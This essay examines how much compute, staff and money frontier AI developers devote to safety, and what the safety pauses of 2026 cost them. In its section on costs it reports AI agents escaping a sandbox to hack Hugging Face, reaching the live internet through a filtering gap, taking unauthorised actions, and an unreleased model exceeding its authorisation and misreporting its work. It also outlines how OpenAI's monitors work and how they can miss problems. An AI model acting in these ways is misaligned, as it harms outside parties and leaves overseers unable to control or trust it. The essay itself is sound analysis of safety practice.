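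We could learn more from the refused requests if we knew how often OpenAI's leaders refused other teams. Chips were scarce, and they presumably turned down many requests for extra capacity. Suppose they refused 90% of the Superalignment team's requests. If they also refused 85% of everyone else's, the main cause was a general shortage. If they refused only 20% of everyone else's, they were treating safety research as a low priority despite publicly promising the opposite. Nobody has published the OpenAI records that could show which case is closer to the truth.

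Colleagues' opinions of Altman are weak evidence of what he intended when OpenAI made the pledge in July 2023. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation in which people close to Altman questioned whether he could be trusted. The investigation drew on memos in which OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, described what they saw as a pattern of deception. These allegations are serious and come from people who worked closely with him, but both men went on to found competing companies, and Amodei had left OpenAI more than two years before the pledge. General doubts about Altman's honesty also don't establish what he intended with this pledge.

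The terms of the pledge offer a little more evidence about whether OpenAI was sincere. OpenAI left the amount, the schedule and the recipient unclear, and a company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to specify them. However, a sincere company that was moving fast might have been just as careless, particularly if the researchers who wrote the announcement expected to be around to argue for their share. Its listed authors, Leike and Sutskever, both seem to have wanted the compute very much.

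OpenAI's actions in the pledge's final year could be more informative than its actions in the first. Giving up a fifth of its chips in 2023 would have been hard, and even a company that sincerely cared about the research might have failed to do it. By 2027, the same amount of compute will probably be a very small part of OpenAI's total, so a shortage of chips will be a much weaker excuse if the company still hasn't delivered it.

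## How much compute, staff and money goes to safety now?

The best public figures suggest that safety gets a single-digit percentage of frontier developers' research compute and a smaller percentage of their staff. None of the five largest developers seems to have published what share of its spending goes to safety.

These figures are rough, and developers have objected to being judged by them. OpenAI has argued that safety work happens across the company, so counting one team misses much of it. Anthropic has argued that safety research needs less compute than training a frontier model. If either is right, the public figures understate the effort, and we can roughly estimate by how much.

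### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6% of its R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. It published the figure on 17 September, along with measurements of the share of its research that AI systems do and how closely it oversees them. Anthropic tracks compute to see where developers concentrate their efforts, and considers it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It also described its methods so that other developers could take the same measurements. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI don't appear to have published anything comparable.

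IT之家 reports that Anthropic calls 6% a conservative estimate because it excludes research that advances both safety and capability. It also excludes the compute used to run safety classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers.

The first exclusion could greatly change the reported figure. Suppose 6% of R&D compute goes to pure safety research, 20% to work that serves both safety and capabilities, and 74% to pure capability research. The company could report anything from 6% to 26%, depending on how it counted the mixed work. Anthropic's use of the narrow definition makes its figure easier to believe, since a company that mainly wanted to look good would have chosen the broad one. It would still be useful to know how much compute goes to mixed work.

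The effect of the second exclusion depends on how much compute the classifiers use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) includes a made-up example of the breakdown that Larsen and Dean want developers to publish. In it, 64% of a developer's compute goes to capability research, 4% to other research such as safety, 4% to safety classifiers and 19% to customers, with most of the rest idle. The other research is about 6% of R&D compute (4 of 68 points), which happens to match Anthropic's share. Adding the classifiers to that research would double the total from 4% to 8% of all compute.

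The 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023 was a share of a much smaller total than Anthropic's 6%, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. In the earlier example of a fleet that triples every year, a fifth of the 2023 fleet is only 0.7% of the whole fleet by the pledge's fourth year. If Anthropic divided its compute as in Larsen and Dean's example, its 6% of R&D compute would be 4% of its whole fleet, nearly six times the 0.7% share.

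One week's figure can't show a trend or a yearly average, because safety's share changes as large training runs start and stop, even if safety researchers use the same number of chips throughout. For example, if they use 6 units of compute every week, their share is 6% when all R&D uses 100 units, 4% when a large training run raises the total to 150, and 8% in a quiet week of 75. The July figure is still good evidence that Anthropic wasn't giving a third of its R&D compute to pure safety research that week. Anthropic also chose which week to report and could have picked a flattering one, although 6% isn't an obviously flattering figure.

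Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, which two outlets explain differently. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, AI-driven research used about 12% of R&D compute, twice as much as safety. IT之家 instead reports that safety used 12% of the compute that went to AI-driven research. EconoTimes' version fits better with the rest of the document, in which Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, because a company would have to measure that share to limit it. If IT之家 is right, safety's share of compute is twice as large in AI-driven research as in Anthropic's research overall. AI-driven research then used at most half of R&D compute, because 12% of any larger share would exceed the 6% that safety used in total.

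### "A substantial fraction of our efforts"

A few days before Anthropic released these numbers, its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had "always devoted a substantial fraction of our efforts" to AI risks. Some readers might take this to mean a fifth or a quarter of the company's resources, which is well above 6%.

The two statements don't contradict each other, though, because Amodei was writing about studying the risks, addressing them, informing the public and arguing for regulation. Much of that work takes lawyers, writers and researchers but little compute. He also didn't say what he was measuring or how large a fraction he would call substantial, so his sentence is a general statement of priority that no compute figure could disprove.

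The 6% is more useful because it gives outsiders a baseline. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic intended to "redouble efforts" on safety and alignment. The July measurement predates his essay, so repeating it with the same method could show whether safety researchers got more of the chips. Anthropic hopes to keep publishing these data and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company. It also expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow down.

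Some critics care more about the 94% of Anthropic's R&D compute that doesn't go to safety. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of complaints about Anthropic, including how much compute it uses to speed up AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei replied that this was ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown. A higher safety share wouldn't necessarily satisfy Calvin. If Anthropic doubled its R&D compute and raised safety's share from 6% to 10%, safety research would get more than three times as much compute, but everything else would still get 91% more.

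### Counting the people

In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) looked at staffing at the leading developers. She called her numbers a rough estimate and wrote that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error next to the money spent on making the systems more powerful.

Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI), according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's online summary of Olson's column. That is about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employed. OpenAI had about 200 of the 373 and xAI had two or three, which leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

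The count gives OpenAI more safety staff than Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, which is surprising because OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024. The figure could be right, since OpenAI is large and its product is very widely used. But the four companies may also use the word "safety" differently. Mentat complains that what the count measures is undefined. One employee with "safety" in their job title might block harmful answers in a chatbot, while another studies whether future models could deceive their makers.

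The denominator is also broad, since the 11,000 presumably include salespeople, recruiters and accountants. If a third of the 11,000 did research (an invented share), the 373 would be about 10% of the researchers.

News about safety teams opening and closing is hard to connect to these totals. OpenAI's Superalignment team had roughly 25 members left when the company disbanded it. Removing another team of that size from Olson's count would lower safety's share of staff only from 3.4% to 3.2%. Losing such a team could still do serious damage if few other people were working on the same problem. Safety teams can also grow while their share of staff shrinks. If the four companies doubled their total staff and increased their safety staff by half, they would have about 560 people on safety, but safety's share would fall to about 2.5%.

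The disputed closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team and Anthropic's transfer of staff to security and monitoring both happened in 2026, after Olson's column. Her estimate can't be updated for either change without knowing how many people were involved.

### Are ordinary teams doing the work?

OpenAI's argument about work across the company applies to staff as well as compute, because Olson's count leaves out product engineers who spend only part of their time on safety.

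The table shows what Olson's figure would be if the other 10,600 or so employees also spent some of their time on safety. It converts their hours into full-time jobs.

| Average time other employees spend on safety | Equivalent full-time safety staff | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 373 | 3.4% |
| 2% | About 590 | 5.3% |
| 5% | About 900 | 8.2% |
| 10% | About 1,440 | 13.1% |

If everyone else spent half a day a week (10% of their time) on safety, they would contribute nearly three times as much work as the specialists. So this objection could be important even if each person did only a little. But 10% is a high average for a group that includes salespeople and accountants. If only a third of the group did any safety work, each of those employees would have to spend 30% of their time on it to reach that average.

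If ordinary teams do a lot of safety work, as the objection claims, Anthropic should have a large category of research that serves both safety and capability, because those teams mostly try to improve products. A developer that makes this argument could support it by publishing how much compute that category uses. If the mixed work came to only 2% of R&D compute, even counting all of it as safety research would raise Anthropic's share from 6% to 8%.

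The staff and compute figures could both leave out some safety work, so a developer could greatly expand its safeguards without changing either percentage. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work for further checks each week and pass about 50 of the most urgent to people. This monitoring needs few staff, so it hardly affects a headcount, and Anthropic's compute figure excludes at least its safety classifiers.

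The objection is weaker for research into future risks. A product team has a commercial reason to stop its model from giving dangerous advice or ignoring instructions, but much less reason to work out how people could control a model far more capable than today's. Its managers probably also face the career pressures that Bower described. Ordinary teams may therefore do a large share of the safeguard work but leave most of the longer-term research to specialists.

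### What the companies publish

Publications are easier for outsiders to count than chips or staff. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 posts from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016, the Anthropic posts to 2021 and the DeepMind papers only to 2023. Finke used an AI model, Gemini-Flash-3, to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then classed each title as safety or not and fitted a trend for each company.

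Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that people judging only by recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

In a cross-posted version of the analysis, however, Finke described it as an accurate measurement with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know. The companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did. OpenAI seemed more selective than Anthropic about what it put on its blog, and a post on a company's website differs from an entry in an index of papers. Finke also suggested that Anthropic might be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams published more.

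Readers of that version pointed out further problems. Some of Anthropic's alignment research appears only on a separate blog, which Finke's program had not searched. Developers rarely publish the research that makes their best language models stronger, but they readily publish scientific applications, and Google DeepMind does a lot of that work. This would lower safety's share of DeepMind's publications even if it put as much effort as its rivals into making its language models safe. Finke had also heard from safety researchers at DeepMind that it was harder for them to get resources or permission to publish. If so, DeepMind's publications would understate how much safety research it does.

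Suppose a developer carries out 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects a year, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 9 of the capability projects. Safety makes up 10% of its research but 47% of its publications. If it publishes 18 capability projects the next year, safety's share of publications falls to 31%, although the research hasn't changed. The decline at Anthropic may have happened this way, or it may reflect a real change in priorities.

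The samples are also small. Anthropic's 86 posts over five years average about 17 a year, so moving two posts in one year from one category to the other would change that year's share by about 12 percentage points. Finke considers a much better comparison to be the AI Safety Index, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies.

### What the accounts show

Company accounts show how much developers spend on research, but not how much of that goes to safety. The table shows Epoch AI's percentage breakdown of expenses at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai.

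| | Anthropic, 2025 | Minimax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with "other") | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |

The figures for Minimax and Z.ai come from their stock-market filings. Those for Anthropic are more speculative, because Epoch AI estimated them from press reports of the company's projections in December 2025. Epoch AI counted the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training models as its R&D compute. If 6% of that had gone to safety research, it would have come to about $250 million. This is only a rough estimate, because the 6% share comes from one week in 2026 and the spending is from 2025.

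Anthropic's spending has since grown substantially. It spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than Merck or Eli Lilly did, according to R&D World. If 3% of that went to safety, the amount was about $290 million in six months. If 10% did, it was about $970 million.

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company submits before selling shares to the public. A safety budget in such a filing would carry more weight than one in a blog post, because investors can sue over false statements. The ten main takeaways listed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) include several large sums, such as $131 billion in available funds and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, but no amount for safety. Mowshowitz follows AI safety closely, so he would probably have mentioned a clear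 safety figure if the filing had one.

He also thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He said that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors who accept that argument have a reason to want more compute to go to capability research.

With $131 billion available, Anthropic could afford to spend much more on safety research. Chips and experienced researchers are harder to get than money, partly because the company has to commit to buying computing capacity long in advance. Promising either would therefore be a stronger sign that it takes safety seriously than promising the same value in cash.

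OpenAI's most prominent recent funding promise comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about 27% of the company. In 2026 it pledged to give away at least $1 billion over the following year, as part of a commitment to give $25 billion eventually. Its holding was then worth more than $150 billion, so $1 billion would be less than 0.7% of it. American foundations are commonly required by law to give away at least 5% a year. That rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, but 5% of its holding would be more than $7 billion a year. A new foundation may reasonably need time to learn how to give away billions well, but its plans would be easier to judge if it published a schedule for the remaining $24 billion.

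The pledge also covers charity in general. If a tenth of the first $1 billion went to AI safety, that $100 million would pay for a great deal of outside research, but it wouldn't shift any of OpenAI's own compute from capability research to safety research. Anthropic's recent 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund, which Amodei listed among the things the company had done at a commercial cost, doesn't shift compute to safety research either. Such gifts can be expensive for shareholders without affecting how the company divides its compute and staff.

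### Does safety need people more than chips?

Anthropic's argument about compute is plausible. Many safety researchers study existing models, which usually takes far less compute than training a new one. A developer could therefore assign many people to safety and still report that only a small share of its compute goes to safety.

Anthropic's 6% share of R&D compute for safety is compatible with a quarter of its researchers working on safety. Each of them would then use about 19% as much compute as a colleague in another area. If 10% of researchers worked on safety, each would use about 57% as much. Neither ratio seems absurd, since one large training run can occupy a big part of a company's hardware.

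Olson's count makes such a high share less likely, at least across the four companies. If her 373 people were a quarter of all the researchers, the companies would have had only about 1,500 researchers among more than 11,000 employees, which seems low for businesses that depend on research. But if many people work part-time on safety, her count is too low and this argument is weaker, so the two objections strengthen each other.

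Even if a quarter of Anthropic's researchers did work on safety, safety would still get a modest share of research money, because so much of that money goes to compute. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 include $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. If the whole $2.9 billion had paid for researchers, and safety had received a quarter of it plus 6% of the compute, safety would have received about $970 million out of $7 billion, or 14%. The true share would have been lower, because some of the $2.9 billion paid for salespeople, lawyers and offices.

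Some safety research can be cheap. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment, which the company published in April 2026, that gave AI agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. At that price, $250 million would pay for the compute for nearly 14,000 such projects.

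However, the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Researchers can only find out whether a safety technique works on the largest models by testing it on them, which costs far more. People still had to choose the problem and decide how to score the answers.

The experiment also suggests that the argument will become less convincing. The agents used compute to do work that would otherwise have taken researchers' time. By August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. As agents take over more of the research, the amount of safety research a company can do will depend more on how much compute it gives them. OpenAI's Superalignment team was already planning for this in 2023.

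Even then, the team wanted more chips than it got. A developer that says its safety researchers don't need much compute could support the claim by publishing how much they asked for and how often it refused their requests.

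## Have safety commitments cost developers time, compute or sales?

OpenAI and Anthropic each lost several weeks of training to safety problems in 2026, and OpenAI also cancelled a release. Neither company has said how much money it lost. Published rules clearly required only some of these slowdowns. Several followed incidents in which the companies' own AI agents attacked outsiders or got past restrictions, which would have given almost any developer reason to stop.

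Developers give up little under a conditional commitment until its conditions are met, so there was not much to observe before 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described OpenAI's August slowdown as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

| When (2026) | What the developer did | Did a published rule require it? | How long it lasted |
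|---|---|---|---|
| July or August | OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning | Probably not | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI held back work on Astra, including its largest planned run | Yes, in general terms | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| From August | OpenAI expanded its monitoring | Safeguards yes, this system no | Continuing |
| September | OpenAI paused work on its most capable models | Arguably | Up to 11 days |
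| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Arguably | About a month, until a successor |
| Summer | Anthropic paused training of unreleased models | Unclear | Several weeks |
| November | Anthropic postponed its next model's main training | Apparently not | At least six weeks |

### OpenAI's first pause

In July, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from doing research work that could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

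The second trigger came on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. OpenAI therefore said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

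The framework probably didn't cause the two-week pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates OpenAI's first halt to July. If that is right, OpenAI halted before making the finding that triggers the rule, and the attack on Hugging Face was reason enough to stop.

The framework better explains the delays after 7 August. On 18 August a significant number of Astra's training runs and tests were still on hold because they didn't meet the new security standards. OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said that week that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*). The largest planned run restarted ten days later, though OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. OpenAI set the new standards and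 decided when it had met them, so it controlled how long they delayed its work.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. We can't work it out from the length of the pause, because chips that stop training one model can serve customers or run smaller experiments. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, so for a few weeks its safety researchers may have had better access to compute than some of their colleagues in capability research, although it hasn't said how many chips they got. Two weeks is a short delay compared with the 4.1 months in Gan's example, where capability research's share of compute is halved.

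### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI's new monitoring system uses detectors to inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text). The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which cost more to run and search the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The system covers reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as OpenAI's earlier Sol model. After 7 August, OpenAI extended it to all use of Astra with tools.

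OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the models on the monitored work. If that work took up a quarter of OpenAI's compute (an illustrative figure), monitoring would use another 5%, the same share that safety research gets in Gan's example. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for monitoring, according to Constantin.

Developers also lose time to interruptions. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they must pause the run (Fortune, 2026). A careful team will pause some harmless runs. The system may still miss problems, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what it is trying to do.

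This is the clearest example any developer has disclosed of a safety measure that continually uses compute. The measure also protects OpenAI from a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, and the company could hardly have restarted its riskiest training without something like it.

### Selling a restricted Astra

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It first limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, and planned to follow this with a programme for people who defend computer systems.

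Ordinary customers also got a less convenient product. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through another company's software stops. Businesses pay for agents that can work unattended for hours, so some may have chosen a rival's product. OpenAI expected the safeguards to disrupt legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted, but it has published no estimate of lost sales.

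Some of the safety work made Astra a better product. OpenAI ran tests that gave models very hard tasks and tempted them to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Customers want an agent that sticks to its task, so OpenAI would have had reason to pay for part of this work even without its safety commitments.

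### A second pause and a cancelled release

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the network's address filtering and reached a public chatbot. The agent was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, and OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

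Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with the models in offline environments. The wider pause may have been shorter, at about six days, because Condon dates the decision to begin it to 25 September. It also stopped tests of the most capable models, so it probably delayed some safety research too.

Whether a rule required it is debatable. OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical, so it had to keep adequate safeguards around it during development, and the agent had just shown that one of them was inadequate. But OpenAI was still working on a framework on 28 September, when it wrote that developers should need safety documentation to continue such training.

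The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Customers had expected it in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

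The framework forbids releasing a Critical model without adequate safeguards, but it sets no pass mark for evaluations like these, so OpenAI could have released the model. Mowshowitz reported that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI therefore lost about a month of any extra revenue from the update, while the original Astra stayed on sale. It may also have reused much of the work on the update in GPT-6.2 Astra.

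### Anthropic's pause that it didn't mention

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued in a report that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than companies acting alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By August their positions looked almost reversed, as OpenAI had paused and Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

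Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The pause must have fallen between late July and early September, so it may well have been in effect when Anthropic made its August statement. Anthropic could have meant that its guardrails made any further pause unnecessary, but outsiders who read the statement at the time would have got the wrong impression.

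Like OpenAI, Anthropic has offered some models to selected partners first, which delays revenue from other customers. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to make choices that fit its mission, but his statement includes no amounts.

### Has Anthropic reached its own threshold?

Under Anthropic's policy, a model can count as "highly capable" if AI has doubled the pace of progress. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

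Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold in its policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) relies on a METR report that she didn't work on. The report found that Anthropic's capabilities had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and concluded that AI automation was probably most of the reason progress was still so fast. Anthropic's policy uses a similar comparison with an earlier period, so this result is more relevant than a comparison of research with and without AI tools.

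Cotra also calculated how much faster researchers would have to work to produce this result. If better chips and larger training runs normally multiply capabilities by 3 in a year, and better methods multiply them by another 3, the total is 9. Doubling the pace raises the year's total to 81 (9 × 9). If compute still contributes only a factor of 3, methods must contribute 27, which is three years' worth at the normal pace. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so working three times as fast isn't enough. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the compute for experiments doesn't grow faster, researchers would need about nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten as easier discoveries run out. Anthropic staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their work by a factor of about 12.

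That agreement is suggestive, but people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. The public version of the report also leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the true acceleration was slightly less than double, the phrase "may imminently meet" would be accurate.

After a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic's policy requires a delay only if the company has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe. If the race is close and even one of those competitors can't make that case, the policy doesn't require a delay.

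Anthropic then delayed its next model's pretraining anyway, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He did not mention the threshold or the policy's conditions in that passage.

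Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and other safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). That is many compared with the total of about 170 full-time safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind implied by Olson's March estimate. These employees had been working to make models more capable, so Anthropic gave up something it valued, though how much depends on how long they stay.

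### Contracts that make slowing down expensive

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* argued that the real test of OpenAI's framework is whether the company follows it under commercial pressure. Some of the strongest pressure on developers comes from contracts they have already signed. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic will pay them over many years and its revenue is growing quickly, but that revenue has to keep growing to cover the payments.

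A short pause in training needn't waste chips, since Anthropic can use them to serve customers. Delaying the next model costs more, because the developer needs the extra revenue from that model to pay for capacity it has already ordered. Suppose a developer owes $120 billion for compute next year. It would earn $70 billion over the year with its current model, or $140 billion with its next one. This example ignores the developer's other costs.

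| Delay to the next model | Revenue for the year | Left after paying for compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | $140 billion | $20 billion |
| Six weeks | About $132 billion | About $12 billion |
| 15 weeks | About $120 billion | About zero |
| Six months | $105 billion | −$15 billion |

This developer could afford a six-week delay, but a six-month delay would put it in serious difficulty. If its contracts let it hand back a quarter of its chips during those six months, it would save $15 billion and break even. Short-term contracts make it easier to hand back chips, but they cost more. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

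Long compute contracts in effect commit a developer to keep growing. Its leaders may sincerely promise to stop if a model is dangerous, then find that stopping for long enough would threaten the company. But they can still choose how to use the chips. During a delay, the developer could give safety researchers far more compute without buying more, although it would lose what customers would have paid for that capacity.

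### Why did they accept these costs?

OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of how much its leaders care about safety, because the company also had commercial and political reasons to pause. After its agents had broken into another company, OpenAI had to worry about lawsuits and customers' trust, and a second attack would have made both problems worse. By 10 August, lawmakers were also stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). President Trump, however, said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI was more likely trying to prevent future rules than obeying an order.

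OpenAI stopped a single run after the 20 September incident, but Condon reports that it decided on the wider halt hours after disclosing that other agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Bad publicity may have pressured the company into the wider halt, or its engineers may have needed five days to discover how serious the gap was.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a commitment to safety. The model was about to earn money, and outsiders would not have seen the internal evaluations it failed. But a coding agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, and OpenAI's safety record was already in the news. A company that cared only about sales might therefore have shelved the model too.

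Anthropic didn't disclose its summer pause until September, so the pause can't have been meant to impress the public. But it followed incidents, so fear of liability could explain it just as well as concern for safety.

Fear of liability is a weaker explanation for the six-week delay in November, since Amodei says no incident caused it. Anthropic had other reasons to delay. Better security for the weights protects its most valuable asset from theft, and the delay supported Amodei's case for laws that would also slow its rivals. An analysis from Fudan University interprets Anthropic's June proposal for a pause as part of a long-term strategy to build a reputation for safety. Anthropic would not have fallen behind during that pause, because it would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop together. But in November Anthropic delayed alone, which gave its competitors six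 weeks to catch up.

That assumes Anthropic could otherwise have started in November. If its chips or data weren't going to be ready until January, the delay would hardly have set it back. A training schedule from before the decision would show when it could have started, but Anthropic hasn't published one.

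## Can outsiders check how much goes to safety?

Nobody outside a frontier developer can yet confirm how much of its compute goes to safety research. Anthropic's figure of about 6%, for example, comes from the company itself. In November 2026 researchers published detailed proposals for an outside audit of such figures. Such an audit could probably show whether a company had sharply cut capability research. It would be less reliable for measuring safety research, which uses far less compute and is harder to define.

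### The border between safety and capability

Some research makes a model both safer and more capable. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to give answers that the second one scores highly. Alignment researchers helped develop the method because it can teach a model goals that nobody knows how to write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The method later helped make ChatGPT a successful product. An auditor could reasonably have classed the compute for this work as safety research, capability research or both.

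Researchers may also seek out projects like this. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a blog post written partly for people who work on capabilities, describes the incentives for individuals and organizations to choose work that advances both capabilities and alignment. If developers came under pressure to report more safety research, the overlap could grow, because these projects would let them report more at little commercial cost.

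Test scores don't settle which work counts as safety research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models on tests of safety and general capability, and found that models that were more capable overall also did better on many of the safety tests. One such test checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and a more knowledgeable model will usually repeat fewer of them. A developer could therefore raise some of its safety scores by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

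The border between safety and capability research also affects how much developers give up by making a pledge. In Gan's model, a developer loses little by committing a constant share to safety before anyone knows how well the research will work, unless that research also advances capability.

### Defining capability work instead

Westover and Sheffield (2026) focus on capabilities work rather than safety work in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want to slow AI development by limiting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, so they define that work and exempt some other work from the limit.

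Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of capability work. Cutting the compute for this work should slow AI progress substantially, and it should do so even if companies relabel or adjust their projects to avoid the limit. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. The simplest definition that meets all three would count everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield prefer a more complicated one, with exemptions that include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". It leaves companies free to use their remaining compute for safety and to keep serving outside customers, which spreads power and information about what the models can do.

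In doubtful cases, the definition is meant to count harmless work as capability research rather than let real capability research escape the limit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, would presumably count as capability research, however much it improved safety. How the definition treats activities that use very little compute is considered unimportant.

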